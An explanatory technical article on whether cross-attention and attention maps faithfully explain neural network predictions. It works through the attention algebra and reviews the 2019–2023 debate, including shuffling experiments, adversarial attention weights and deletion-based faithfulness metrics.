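# Do cross-attention maps faithfully explain a model's predictions?

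## Cross-attention, attention maps and faithful explanation

Cross-attention is a neural network operation that computes, for each vector in one set, a weighted average of the vectors in another. A vector is a list of numbers that represents something in the data, such as a word, a slice of a sound recording or a patch of an image. Translation systems use cross-attention to draw on the source sentence as they translate it, and medical classifiers use it to relate a recording or a scan to a list of clinical signs. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a developer can shade each word or patch by its weight to produce a picture called an attention map.

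Many papers present attention maps as explanations, on the assumption that the brightly shaded words or regions drove the prediction. Critics object that the shading shows only how the network averaged its vectors. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, at first mostly over text classifiers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still treats the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an open research question. The question is easier to examine if we separate the things a map might show. In a simple model, a few lines of algebra give the exact relation between an item's weight and its influence.

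### Queries, keys and values

Most current models use the form of attention that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced together with the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The network computes three kinds of vectors by multiplying its internal vectors with learned matrices. The side that receives information supplies a query q. Each item i on the other side supplies a key kᵢ, which the network compares with the query, and a value vᵢ, which goes into the average. The computation then has three steps:

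eᵢ = q·kᵢ / √dₖ

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The raw score eᵢ measures how well the query and the key match. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors, keeps the raw scores from growing with that length. The middle step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into attention weights aᵢ, and the last step produces the weighted average c. Stacking all queries, keys and values into matrices gives the usual one-line formula:

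Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Three items with raw scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, so the softmax gives them weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to every raw score would leave these weights unchanged. A weight therefore depends on how an item's score compares with the others, and the weights sum to one even when nothing in the input is relevant. The softmax also never outputs an exact zero, so every item stays in the average, even if it looks dark on the map.

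In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same source, so each word of a sentence averages over the words of that sentence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues' translation model uses both. Its encoder, which processes the source sentence, applies self-attention. Its decoder, which produces the translation word by word, applies self-attention to the words produced so far and then cross-attention, with its own vectors as queries and the encoder's output as keys and values. With N queries and N′ attended items, the cross-attention map is a table of N rows and N′ columns in which each row sums to one, and its weights score only the attended items. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025), which studies models of how immune receptors bind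 to protein fragments, notes that such a table doesn't directly measure how much each query token mattered.

Pooling with a learned query is similar to cross-attention but simpler. A classifier that receives a single text has no second source from which to compute a query, so its designers either train one query vector along with the model's other parameters or leave the query out, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes. A trained query is the same for every input, and each text gets a single row of attention weights. Much of the experimental evidence on attention comes from classifiers of this kind. Their averaging step is the same as in cross-attention, so the algebra applies to both, but the experimental results may not, since a translation model has to change its attention weights with every word it produces.

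Two other features of real networks make a cross-attention map harder to interpret. First, a Transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The original model had eight heads in each of six decoder layers, which makes 48 cross-attention maps for one sentence, so a single published heatmap shows either one of these maps or a combination of several. Second, each layer adds the query-side vector to the attention output through a residual connection, so information from the query side can reach the prediction without being multiplied by the attention weights.

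### The claim that attention explains

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tests a view it quotes from an earlier paper by Li and colleagues: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." Later papers are more specific. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes each weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". *RECA-PD* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which presents a speech classifier for Parkinson's disease, calls the classifier's weights "aspect-level importance weights driving the downstream classifier". The view is also common in practice. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews studies published between January 2020 and early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, mainly those that combine several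 kinds of data. Attention-based techniques were the most common form of explanation, and most studies evaluated their explanations unsystematically.

Attention maps are appealing partly because their weights belong to the model's own computation, in which the network multiplies vectors by them. The usual alternative, a saliency map, scores the inputs by a separate calculation, using either gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) or the effect of altering an input. This appeal fits an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that, for high-stakes decisions, one should prefer models whose explanation is part of the prediction over explanations that approximate a model afterwards. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) restates her argument.

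Using the weights also takes little extra compute, since the network already calculates them. *EIVE* (2026), a method for explaining object detectors, combines cross-attention weights from several image scales into one map without adding parameters. But the advantage over gradients is limited, as Bastings and Filippova note that a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention also never store the attention matrix. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), users of such implementations have to recompute the weights from saved internal vectors, though this still takes much less time than running the model again.

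There is a better argument for using cross-attention maps than that they take little compute. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) argues that a cross-attention weight controls how much signal from an image region enters the text side, so removing a heavily weighted region should tend to change the output more. This is a reason to expect a correlation, but it covers only the cross-attention pathway, and the paper adds that later residual connections and layers can transform and redistribute the signal. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) is similarly moderate, arguing that the weights do not directly determine the output but contain information that other explanation methods can use.

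### Three questions about a map

A person looking at a heatmap might want to know any of three things.

1. How did the network weight the vectors?
2. Which attended vectors mattered to the output?
3. Which raw inputs mattered to the output?

The map is useful because it shows exactly how much weight the network gave each vector, provided the caption names the head and layer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, who introduced attention for machine translation, plotted the weights to see which source words each translated word drew on, and the paired words were often translations of each other.

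An attended vector's effect on the output depends on its attention weight, what the vector contains, and what the later layers do with it. If the later layers don't use the vector, even a large weight on it has no effect on the output.

Attention weights are a further step removed from the raw inputs, because the network has usually processed those inputs before attention applies. In the sentence "the film was not good", the encoder may already have carried the negation into the vector at the position of "good". A high weight on "good" would then cover information from both words. This spread of information between positions is called context mixing, and experiments on speech and translation models have measured it. Bastings and Filippova's main objection is that attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each vector may already combine several inputs, whereas most saliency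 methods follow the whole path from input to output. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise warns that the input to an attention module may not be the input to the model.

Most published maps overlay the attention weights on words or pixels, which implies a claim about the raw inputs, but the weights alone show only how attention averages the value vectors.

### Faithful, plausible, explainable by design

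Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor the performance of its users can establish that it is faithful. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation perhaps the worst case, for instance when a judge relies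 on one to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Attention can show this split between matching human judgment and reflecting what the model relied on. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark built from seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME did, with scores of 0.417 and 0.280. LIME is a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. But LIME did better when the researchers deleted each method's highest-ranked words. The model's confidence fell by an average of 0.187 with LIME's ranking and 0.129 with the attention ranking, compared with 0.058 for words chosen at random. The attention ranking therefore carried some information about what the model relied on, but less than its agreement with human readers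 would suggest.

A model is explainable by design if its own computation is meant to serve as the explanation, with no separate method applied afterwards. This definition describes the intent of the design, so a model can meet it even if its explanations turn out to be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, who use the term "inherently interpretable", treat the label as a claim that needs proof and would test such models in the same way as any other explanation. Their example is attention, which was given the label before anyone had checked whether it applied.

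DeYoung and colleagues consider a model faithful by construction if one part selects snippets of text and a separate part predicts from those snippets alone, because the unselected text cannot influence the second part. Soft attention does not guarantee faithfulness, since every item keeps some weight.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so each one fails on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

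### What an attended vector contributes

The gap between weight and influence is easiest to see in a model that ends right after the attention. Suppose the network multiplies the average c by a fixed learned vector θ and adds a constant b. The result is the output score L, which a further function may turn into a probability. Jain and Wallace's classifiers end in this way. Since c is a weighted sum, so is L:

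L = θ·c + b = Σᵢ aᵢ(θ·vᵢ) + b = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ + b

Here sᵢ = θ·vᵢ is the score of the attended vector vᵢ, the value L would take, apart from the constant, if that vector had all the weight. Item i contributes aᵢsᵢ to L. The attention map shows aᵢ but not sᵢ, which can be large, close to zero or negative. A model with several classes has a different θ, and therefore a different sᵢ, for each class. The attention weights don't change, so the map is the same for every class, including those whose scores item i lowers.

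Now delete item i and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one again, which is what the softmax would do if the item had never been there. Each remaining weight aⱼ becomes aⱼ/(1 − aᵢ). Write s̄ = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ for the weighted mean of all the scores before the deletion. The new output is

L₋ᵢ = (s̄ − aᵢsᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ) + b

and subtracting it from L = s̄ + b gives the drop that the deletion causes:

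L − L₋ᵢ = [aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)] · (sᵢ − s̄)

The weight determines only the first factor, which is always positive. The direction of the effect depends on whether the vector's score is above or below the weighted mean. Deleting a vector whose score equals the mean has no effect, whatever its weight.

With the same weights as before (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), scores of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 for the three vectors, and a constant of zero, L = 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37.

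| Item | Weight aᵢ | Own score sᵢ | Contribution aᵢsᵢ | L after deletion | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.52 | +0.15 |

A heatmap would highlight item 1. Deleting that item raises the score from 0.37 to 1.0, so item 1 was lowering the score by diluting item 2. Deleting item 2, which has less than a third of the weight, lowers the score to about −0.04. If the model answers "yes" whenever L is above zero, item 2 is the only one of the three whose deletion changes the answer.

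Setting a vector to zero without rescaling the other weights removes only the contribution aᵢsᵢ. Doing this to item 1 would lower L slightly, to 0.30, whereas deleting the item with rescaling raised L to 1.0. Two deletion experiments on the same model can therefore produce effects in opposite directions, so readers need to know whether the experimenters rescaled the weights.

If all the scores sᵢ are equal, the sum reduces to L = s + b, and every set of weights gives the same output. The vectors can still differ in any way that doesn't affect their scores under θ. More generally, changing the weights can't move L by more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. So if a model's encoder makes its vectors very similar, the attention map can be sharply peaked and still have almost no effect on the prediction.

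Even with unequal scores, other weights usually give the same output. In the example, weights of 0, 0.457 and 0.543 also give L = 0.37, but they put no weight on the item that the original map highlights. With three or more items and a single output score, there are usually infinitely many such alternatives, because one equation cannot determine two or more free weights.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) reached the same point for full Transformers by examining the vectors that the attention weights multiply. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, they proposed measuring the length (the norm) of each vector after it is multiplied by its weight, instead of the weight alone. In BERT, a widely used language model, the marker that separates two passages receives very large weights, but its vectors are short, so it adds little to the average. In the cross-attention of a German–English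 translation model, the weighted lengths matched source words to translated words more accurately than the weights did, with an error rate of 25.0 in the best layer, compared with 29.8 for the weights.

Measuring a vector's length still leaves out its direction, and two long vectors can cancel each other. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) therefore multiply the attention weight by the vector's relative length and by its alignment with the attention output, which gives a share that may be negative. They compared such measures in four language models of seven to eight billion parameters by removing the vectors that each measure ranked highest or lowest. Raw attention weights performed worst in every comparison. Those models use self-attention, and the shares measure what a vector adds to one layer's output, not its effect on the final prediction. When more layers follow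 the attention, a vector has no fixed score of its own, because its effect depends on the other vectors present. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* lists the omission of this kind of interaction between tokens as a limitation of attention weights.

For raw inputs the algebra gains another term. A small change in one input x alters L by two routes:

dL/dx = Σᵢ aᵢ(dsᵢ/dx) + Σᵢ sᵢ(daᵢ/dx)

In the first sum, the input changes the contents of the attended vectors, and with context mixing it may change many of them at once. In the second, it changes the attention weights. A word that receives almost no weight could still decide the outcome by shifting weight from one of its neighbours to another. A bypass would add a third route from input to output that involves no attention weights.

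### Tests of faithfulness

The experiments on attention use a small set of measurements, and the three-item example shows what each can miss.

Rank correlation compares how attention ranks the items with how another importance score ranks them. Jain and Wallace used two such scores, one from gradients and one from leaving out each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. Ranking the three items by how far L drops when each is deleted gives the order 2, 3, 1, and τ with the attention weights is −1/3. Ranking them by the size of the change, ignoring its direction, gives 1, 2, 3, and τ is a perfect 1 even though the map highlights the wrong item. Leave-one-out scores often record only the size. Chaszczewicz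 reports a more basic objection from Neely and colleagues, that agreement with another method shows faithfulness only if that method is close to correct, and the other methods agree poorly among themselves.

A deletion test removes the highest-ranked items and measures the change in the output. The items can be attended vectors or raw inputs, and the test gives evidence about the importance of whichever kind it removes. The results can differ because, after context mixing, the remaining vectors may still hold information from the deleted one. Bastings and Filippova mention a known weakness of the method, which is that text with gaps is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

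DeYoung and colleagues defined two standard scores based on deletion. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted class for the full input x, and let r be the part of x that the explanation ranks highest.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, since removing the important words should lower the probability the model gives its prediction, and low sufficiency, since those words alone should give nearly the same probability. For explanations that rank every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over several cutoffs, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent, and report scores for random rankings for comparison.

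For the three vectors, using the standard logistic function to convert L into a probability, the original prediction is 0.59. Item 1, the most attended, has a comprehensiveness of −0.14 and a sufficiency of 0.07. Item 2 has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of −0.29. Item 1's sufficiency looks good only because a nearly neutral vector on its own gives a probability near one half, which happens to be close to 0.59. Its negative comprehensiveness shows that removing it raises the probability, so both scores are needed to judge an item.

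The last measurement compares two sets of attention weights, a and a′. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of their distances from the midpoint m = ½(a + a′):

JSD(a, a′) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(a′ ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no item has a nonzero weight in both sets. Jain and Wallace used it to search for weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the change in the prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. In the example, the divergence between the original weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the alternative weights of 0, 0.457 and 0.543 is about 0.35, and the output does not change.

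## Text classifiers with shuffled and replaced attention weights

The dispute over attention as an explanation began with two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that the predictions often barely changed. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this result proved less than it seemed to. They used the same kind of model and six of the same datasets, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

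### The classifiers and their data

Jain and Wallace's main model begins with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and outputs one vector per word. It updates an internal state at each word and carries it to the next, so each vector can hold information from the whole text. An attention layer computes a weight for each vector and uses the weights to average the vectors, and a final linear layer turns the average into class probabilities. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained models with a much simpler encoder, which transforms each word separately, without using the other words in the text.

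Seven of the datasets have two classes. SST consists of single sentences labelled as positive or negative, averaging 19 words, and IMDb consists of whole film reviews, averaging 179. In AG News the classifier decides whether an article is about business or world affairs, and in 20 Newsgroups whether a message is about hockey or baseball. Another dataset contains tweets that may mention side effects of drugs. The last two, Diabetes and Anaemia, contain hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. The classifier has to detect a diagnosis of diabetes in the first and tell acute from chronic anaemia in the second.

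Jain and Wallace also trained models for question answering and for inference between two sentences. Unlike the single-text classifiers, these models use cross-attention, because the query comes from a second text.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace calculated Kendall's τ for every test text between the attention weights and two other importance scores, one from gradients and one from leaving out each word in turn.

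On IMDb, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for the simple encoder. On 20 Newsgroups, it was only about 0.1 for the BiLSTM and again 0.65 for the simple encoder. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores was similar, at about 0.3 for the BiLSTM on IMDb. On most datasets, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated considerably more strongly with each other than either did with attention.

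Part of the gap between the encoders follows from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, which keeps the first sum in the formula for dL/dx and drops the second. In the simple encoder, a word affects only its own vector, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by the sensitivity of that vector's score, which guarantees some correlation with the weights. The leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because the model recomputes its weights after each removal. Their correlation with the weights was also higher for the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that context mixing causes this difference, since a BiLSTM's vectors may depend on any word in the text.

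Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, and that the noise in how two methods rank those words lowers τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that correlation stayed higher. They also don't regard either comparison score as the truth about a model, and they admit that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective.

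Wiegreffe and Pinter at first objected to rank correlation as a measure in a blog post. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) later summarised that post in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* In their paper, however, Wiegreffe and Pinter call this part of the evidence convincing and criticise the other two experiments.

### Shuffled weights

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance (TVD), which runs from 0 to 1. With two classes, TVD equals the change in the probability of either class, so a move from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15) is a TVD of 0.05.

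For many texts, the output changed only slightly, even when a single word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted the word "waste", and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

The Diabetes classifier was an exception. When it had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the predicted probability drops when the weight moves away from them.

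Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by checking whether the classifiers needed attention. They trained the same model with all attention weights fixed at the same value and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The F1 score fell slightly on AG News (0.964 to 0.960), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934) and SST (0.831 to 0.822). It fell more on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879), Anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case.

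This is a reasonable way to choose test cases, but it doesn't show whether a particular trained model depends on its attention weights. A model trained with uniform weights can learn vectors that suit them. Training with attention doesn't require such vectors, so a model trained that way may rely on its weights even if another model could perform well without them.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) measured how uniform and shuffled attention weights affect accuracy on IMDb. Training with uniform weights from the start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while imposing them on a model already trained with attention lowered it by 6.3. Shuffling the trained weights lowered it by 5.1 points. A heatmap is an explanation of one trained model, so the drops from changing that model's weights are more relevant.

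*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) found larger effects with a slightly bigger BiLSTM. Shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 3.9 points on AG News, 13.4 on IMDb and 22.4 on Anaemia. On Diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero, meaning the classifier no longer identified any diabetic patients. The 2019 experiments therefore don't show that attention weights never matter in text classifiers.

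Tutek and Šnajder also examined why shuffling often has so little effect. They calculated the probability the model would assign to its original prediction if a single word's vector had all the attention weight. On AG News the average was 0.887, so most vectors would have produced the same prediction alone, and moving weight between vectors with equal scores doesn't change the prediction. On Anaemia, where shuffling had a larger effect, the average was 0.568.

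Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with an added penalty that keeps each vector close to the representation of its own word. On IMDb, the drop caused by shuffling grew from 13.4 points to 43.3, while the F1 score with the trained weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. Adding BiLSTM layers without the penalty shrank the drop, to only 1.4 points on IMDb with three layers, although they consider the results for deeper networks far from conclusive. Both findings support the suspicion that context mixing weakens the link between the map and the prediction.

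### Searching for different weights

Random shuffling shows the effect of typical changes to the weights. In their third experiment, Jain and Wallace looked for the most extreme change they could make without affecting the prediction. For each text they searched for weights a′ that differ as much as possible from the original weights a:

maximise JSD(a′, a), subject to TVD(ŷ(a′), ŷ(a)) ≤ ε

Here ŷ(a) is the model's output with weights a, and the word vectors again stay the same. The threshold ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where having more possible answers makes a large distance easier to reach. The search adjusted the weights by gradient steps, with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε. It also sought several alternatives at once and favoured those that differed from each other.

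Jain and Wallace call the resulting weights adversarial. In every dataset the search found many texts for which very different weights gave nearly the same output, and the divergence between the weights was often close to its maximum of 0.69. For the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, a confident negative. Texts with one dominant weight were only slightly harder to manipulate than the rest. Diabetes was again an exception, because the search mostly found only similar weights when the model had predicted diabetes, though it found very different ones when the model had not.

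That asymmetry makes sense because a summary of a diabetic patient contains words that indicate the disease, while a summary of another patient need not contain words that indicate its absence. For a negative prediction, the model still has to distribute weights that sum to one, but where they go may make little difference. In a task like this, a map for a positive prediction deserves more trust than a map for a negative one.

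Almost any text has alternative attention weights that give nearly the same prediction, because a few class probabilities can't determine so many weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point about IMDb, where an average review has 179 weights and the model reduces them to a single number. The experiment is informative mainly because it measures how much the weights can change.

The threshold also lets the output score L change more when a prediction is confident, because total variation distance compares probabilities rather than scores. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to an L of about 6.2, and L can drop to about 4.4 before the probability falls by 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.04 in L shifts the probability by the same amount. Some of the extreme alternatives may therefore come from texts that the classifier labeled with high confidence.

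Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. An attention layer computes them for every text with the same parameters, which it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights directly, one text at a time, and never showed that any version of the attention layer would produce their replacements. They concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the layer's own parameters.

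Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary by training the model with eight different random seeds, which change its starting parameters. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. On Diabetes they varied a lot for texts without the diagnosis, which makes the adversarial weights for those texts less remarkable. This weakens Jain and Wallace's experiment, but it doesn't make the attention map a more reliable explanation, since two training runs can give different explanations for the same patient.

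For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. Each adversary learned to imitate the predictions of the original model while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. For each text the training minimised

TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(a′ ‖ a)

where ŷ′ and a′ are the adversary's output and weights, ŷ and a are those of the original model, and a larger λ rewards larger differences in attention. The adversary has to find one set of parameters that works for the whole dataset.

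On IMDb, one such adversary had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights and an F1 score of 0.906, slightly above the original model's 0.902. With a larger λ, the divergence rose to 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. On Diabetes, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace exaggerated it. In one IMDb example, Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

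Tutek and Šnajder repeated this test but were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. An adversary trained to copy the original model's predictions also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards attention weights similar to the original's. And a large divergence doesn't show whether the new weights are misleading or highlight different words that are also relevant.

### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

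In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights pick out informative words. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word independently of its neighbours and then averages the results. In most versions, they gave the classifier fixed weights from another source during both training and testing. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Weights used by the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
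|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDb, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones, so the adversary's weights directed it to unhelpful words. Anaemia is an outlier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a skewed dataset and a few highly predictive words that make good weights hard to replace. They conclude that the attention layer learns something meaningful about the relation between words and classes through ordinary training.

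This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because it shows which words are useful to a different classifier. The BiLSTM may have based its own predictions on other information spread across its vectors.

The IMDb adversary in the table scored an F1 of 0.905, but its attention weights reduced the simple classifier's F1 to 0.700. An accurate model can therefore have an attention map that is a poor guide to which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat the 0.700 score as evidence against adversarial explanations, and ordinary training does seem to avoid them. But a user can't tell from such a model's predictions alone that its map is bad. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) also found that models can depend on words they give almost no attention.

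### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Jain and Wallace assume that two very different heatmaps can't both explain the same prediction, as when one attributes the negative rating to "waste" and the other to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, but not necessarily the only one. A model might be able to reach the same answer in several ways and still have used a specific one.

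The strength of this reply depends on what we want from an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, several can be acceptable at once, and we should evaluate them by asking people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that uniqueness is a sensible requirement. They write that when a model can give the same prediction with very different attention weights, analyzing those weights doesn't show how the model gets from inputs to outputs.

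In a response included in Jain and Wiegreffe's talk, Jain accepts that a prediction can have several valid causes but asks whether attention shows which one the model used. Jain also agrees that researchers should study the attention layer and not a single set of weights. But in that case, why do they show heatmaps for a handful of examples?

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "used". In one sense, the network used its attention weights because it multiplied its vectors by them, even if other weights would have given the same prediction. In the other sense, it used them only if they made a difference to the prediction. For example, if all the vectors in a text have the same score, one with a weight of 0.7 supplies most of the total, but deleting it and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 leaves the total unchanged.

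In such a case the map correctly shows where most of the score came from, but the model would have made the same decision without the highlighted vector. Jain and Wallace's experiments count against claims that a model's decision depended on the highlighted vector. Those are the claims that matter to, for example, a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on a particular phrase in the notes.

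The two sides have since moved closer together. In their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter had already confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and said that this should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation. In a plain-language summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warned against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and described heatmaps over the original words as potentially misleading because of context mixing. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in a BiLSTM can be a faithful explanation under conditions that depend on the dataset and the model. They also offered a less favourable reading of the trained adversaries, in which the small changes in prediction and high variation between seeds mean that even the better results don't support using attention as a faithful explanation.

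Current summaries still reflect both positions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that different attention weights can produce the same model output, and describes Wiegreffe and Pinter as treating attention as one possible explanation among others. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw attention unreliable as a causal explanation but notes that people still use it widely to debug and analyse models.

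### Models that take the query from a second text

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their four tests only on binary classification of single texts. Their reply therefore leaves out the part of Jain and Wallace's study that is closest to cross-attention in current models. It comprises three kinds of task:

- CNN consists of news articles of about 760 words, each with a question whose answer is a person, place or other entity in the article.
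- bAbI consists of short artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?". Its three tasks require one, two or three facts from the story.
- SNLI consists of pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis supplies the query, and the model attends to the words of the premise.

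Vashishth and colleagues trained similar models on the same datasets and shuffled the attention weights. The table combines their accuracy figures with Jain and Wallace's correlations, which come from separately trained models. On the harder bAbI tasks, Jain and Wallace's models were much less accurate, at 48 and 62 per cent.

| Task | τ with gradients, BiLSTM | τ with gradients, simple encoder | τ with leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after shuffling (%) |
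|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 96.1 | 28.3 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 95.8 | 27.5 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 92.8 | 26.1 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 | 75.7 | 34.7 |

Shuffling did limited damage to most single-text classifiers, but it badly damages these models. On SNLI, which has three possible answers, accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. Wiegreffe and Pinter had noticed an early sign of this in Jain and Wallace's results, where random shuffling had a considerable effect on the CNN task. The damage to translation models is just as bad. On one English–German dataset, Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.3 to 1.6.

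Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one. They explain the difference by how the models compute their weights. In a single-text classifier with a trained query, a word's raw score depends only on that word's own vector, so the attention layer acts as a gate that lets more or less of each vector through according to its content. When the query comes from a second text, such as a question, the same word gets a different weight for each question.

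But the collapse in accuracy has a simpler explanation. In Vashishth and colleagues' basic model for two texts, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the attended text, so on SNLI the hypothesis can influence the answer only by changing the weights on the premise. Shuffling the weights removes any usable information about the hypothesis, and the model has to guess. When they trained a model with uniform weights from the start, it did no better, with an accuracy of 33.9 per cent.

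This shows that the weights are essential in these models, but not that the most heavily weighted word was the reason for the answer. The BiLSTM's correlations give little support to that idea. Those with gradients were lower on the question-answering tasks than on every single-text dataset except 20 Newsgroups. The collapse also may not occur in a Transformer, where the residual connection gives the query side another route to the output.

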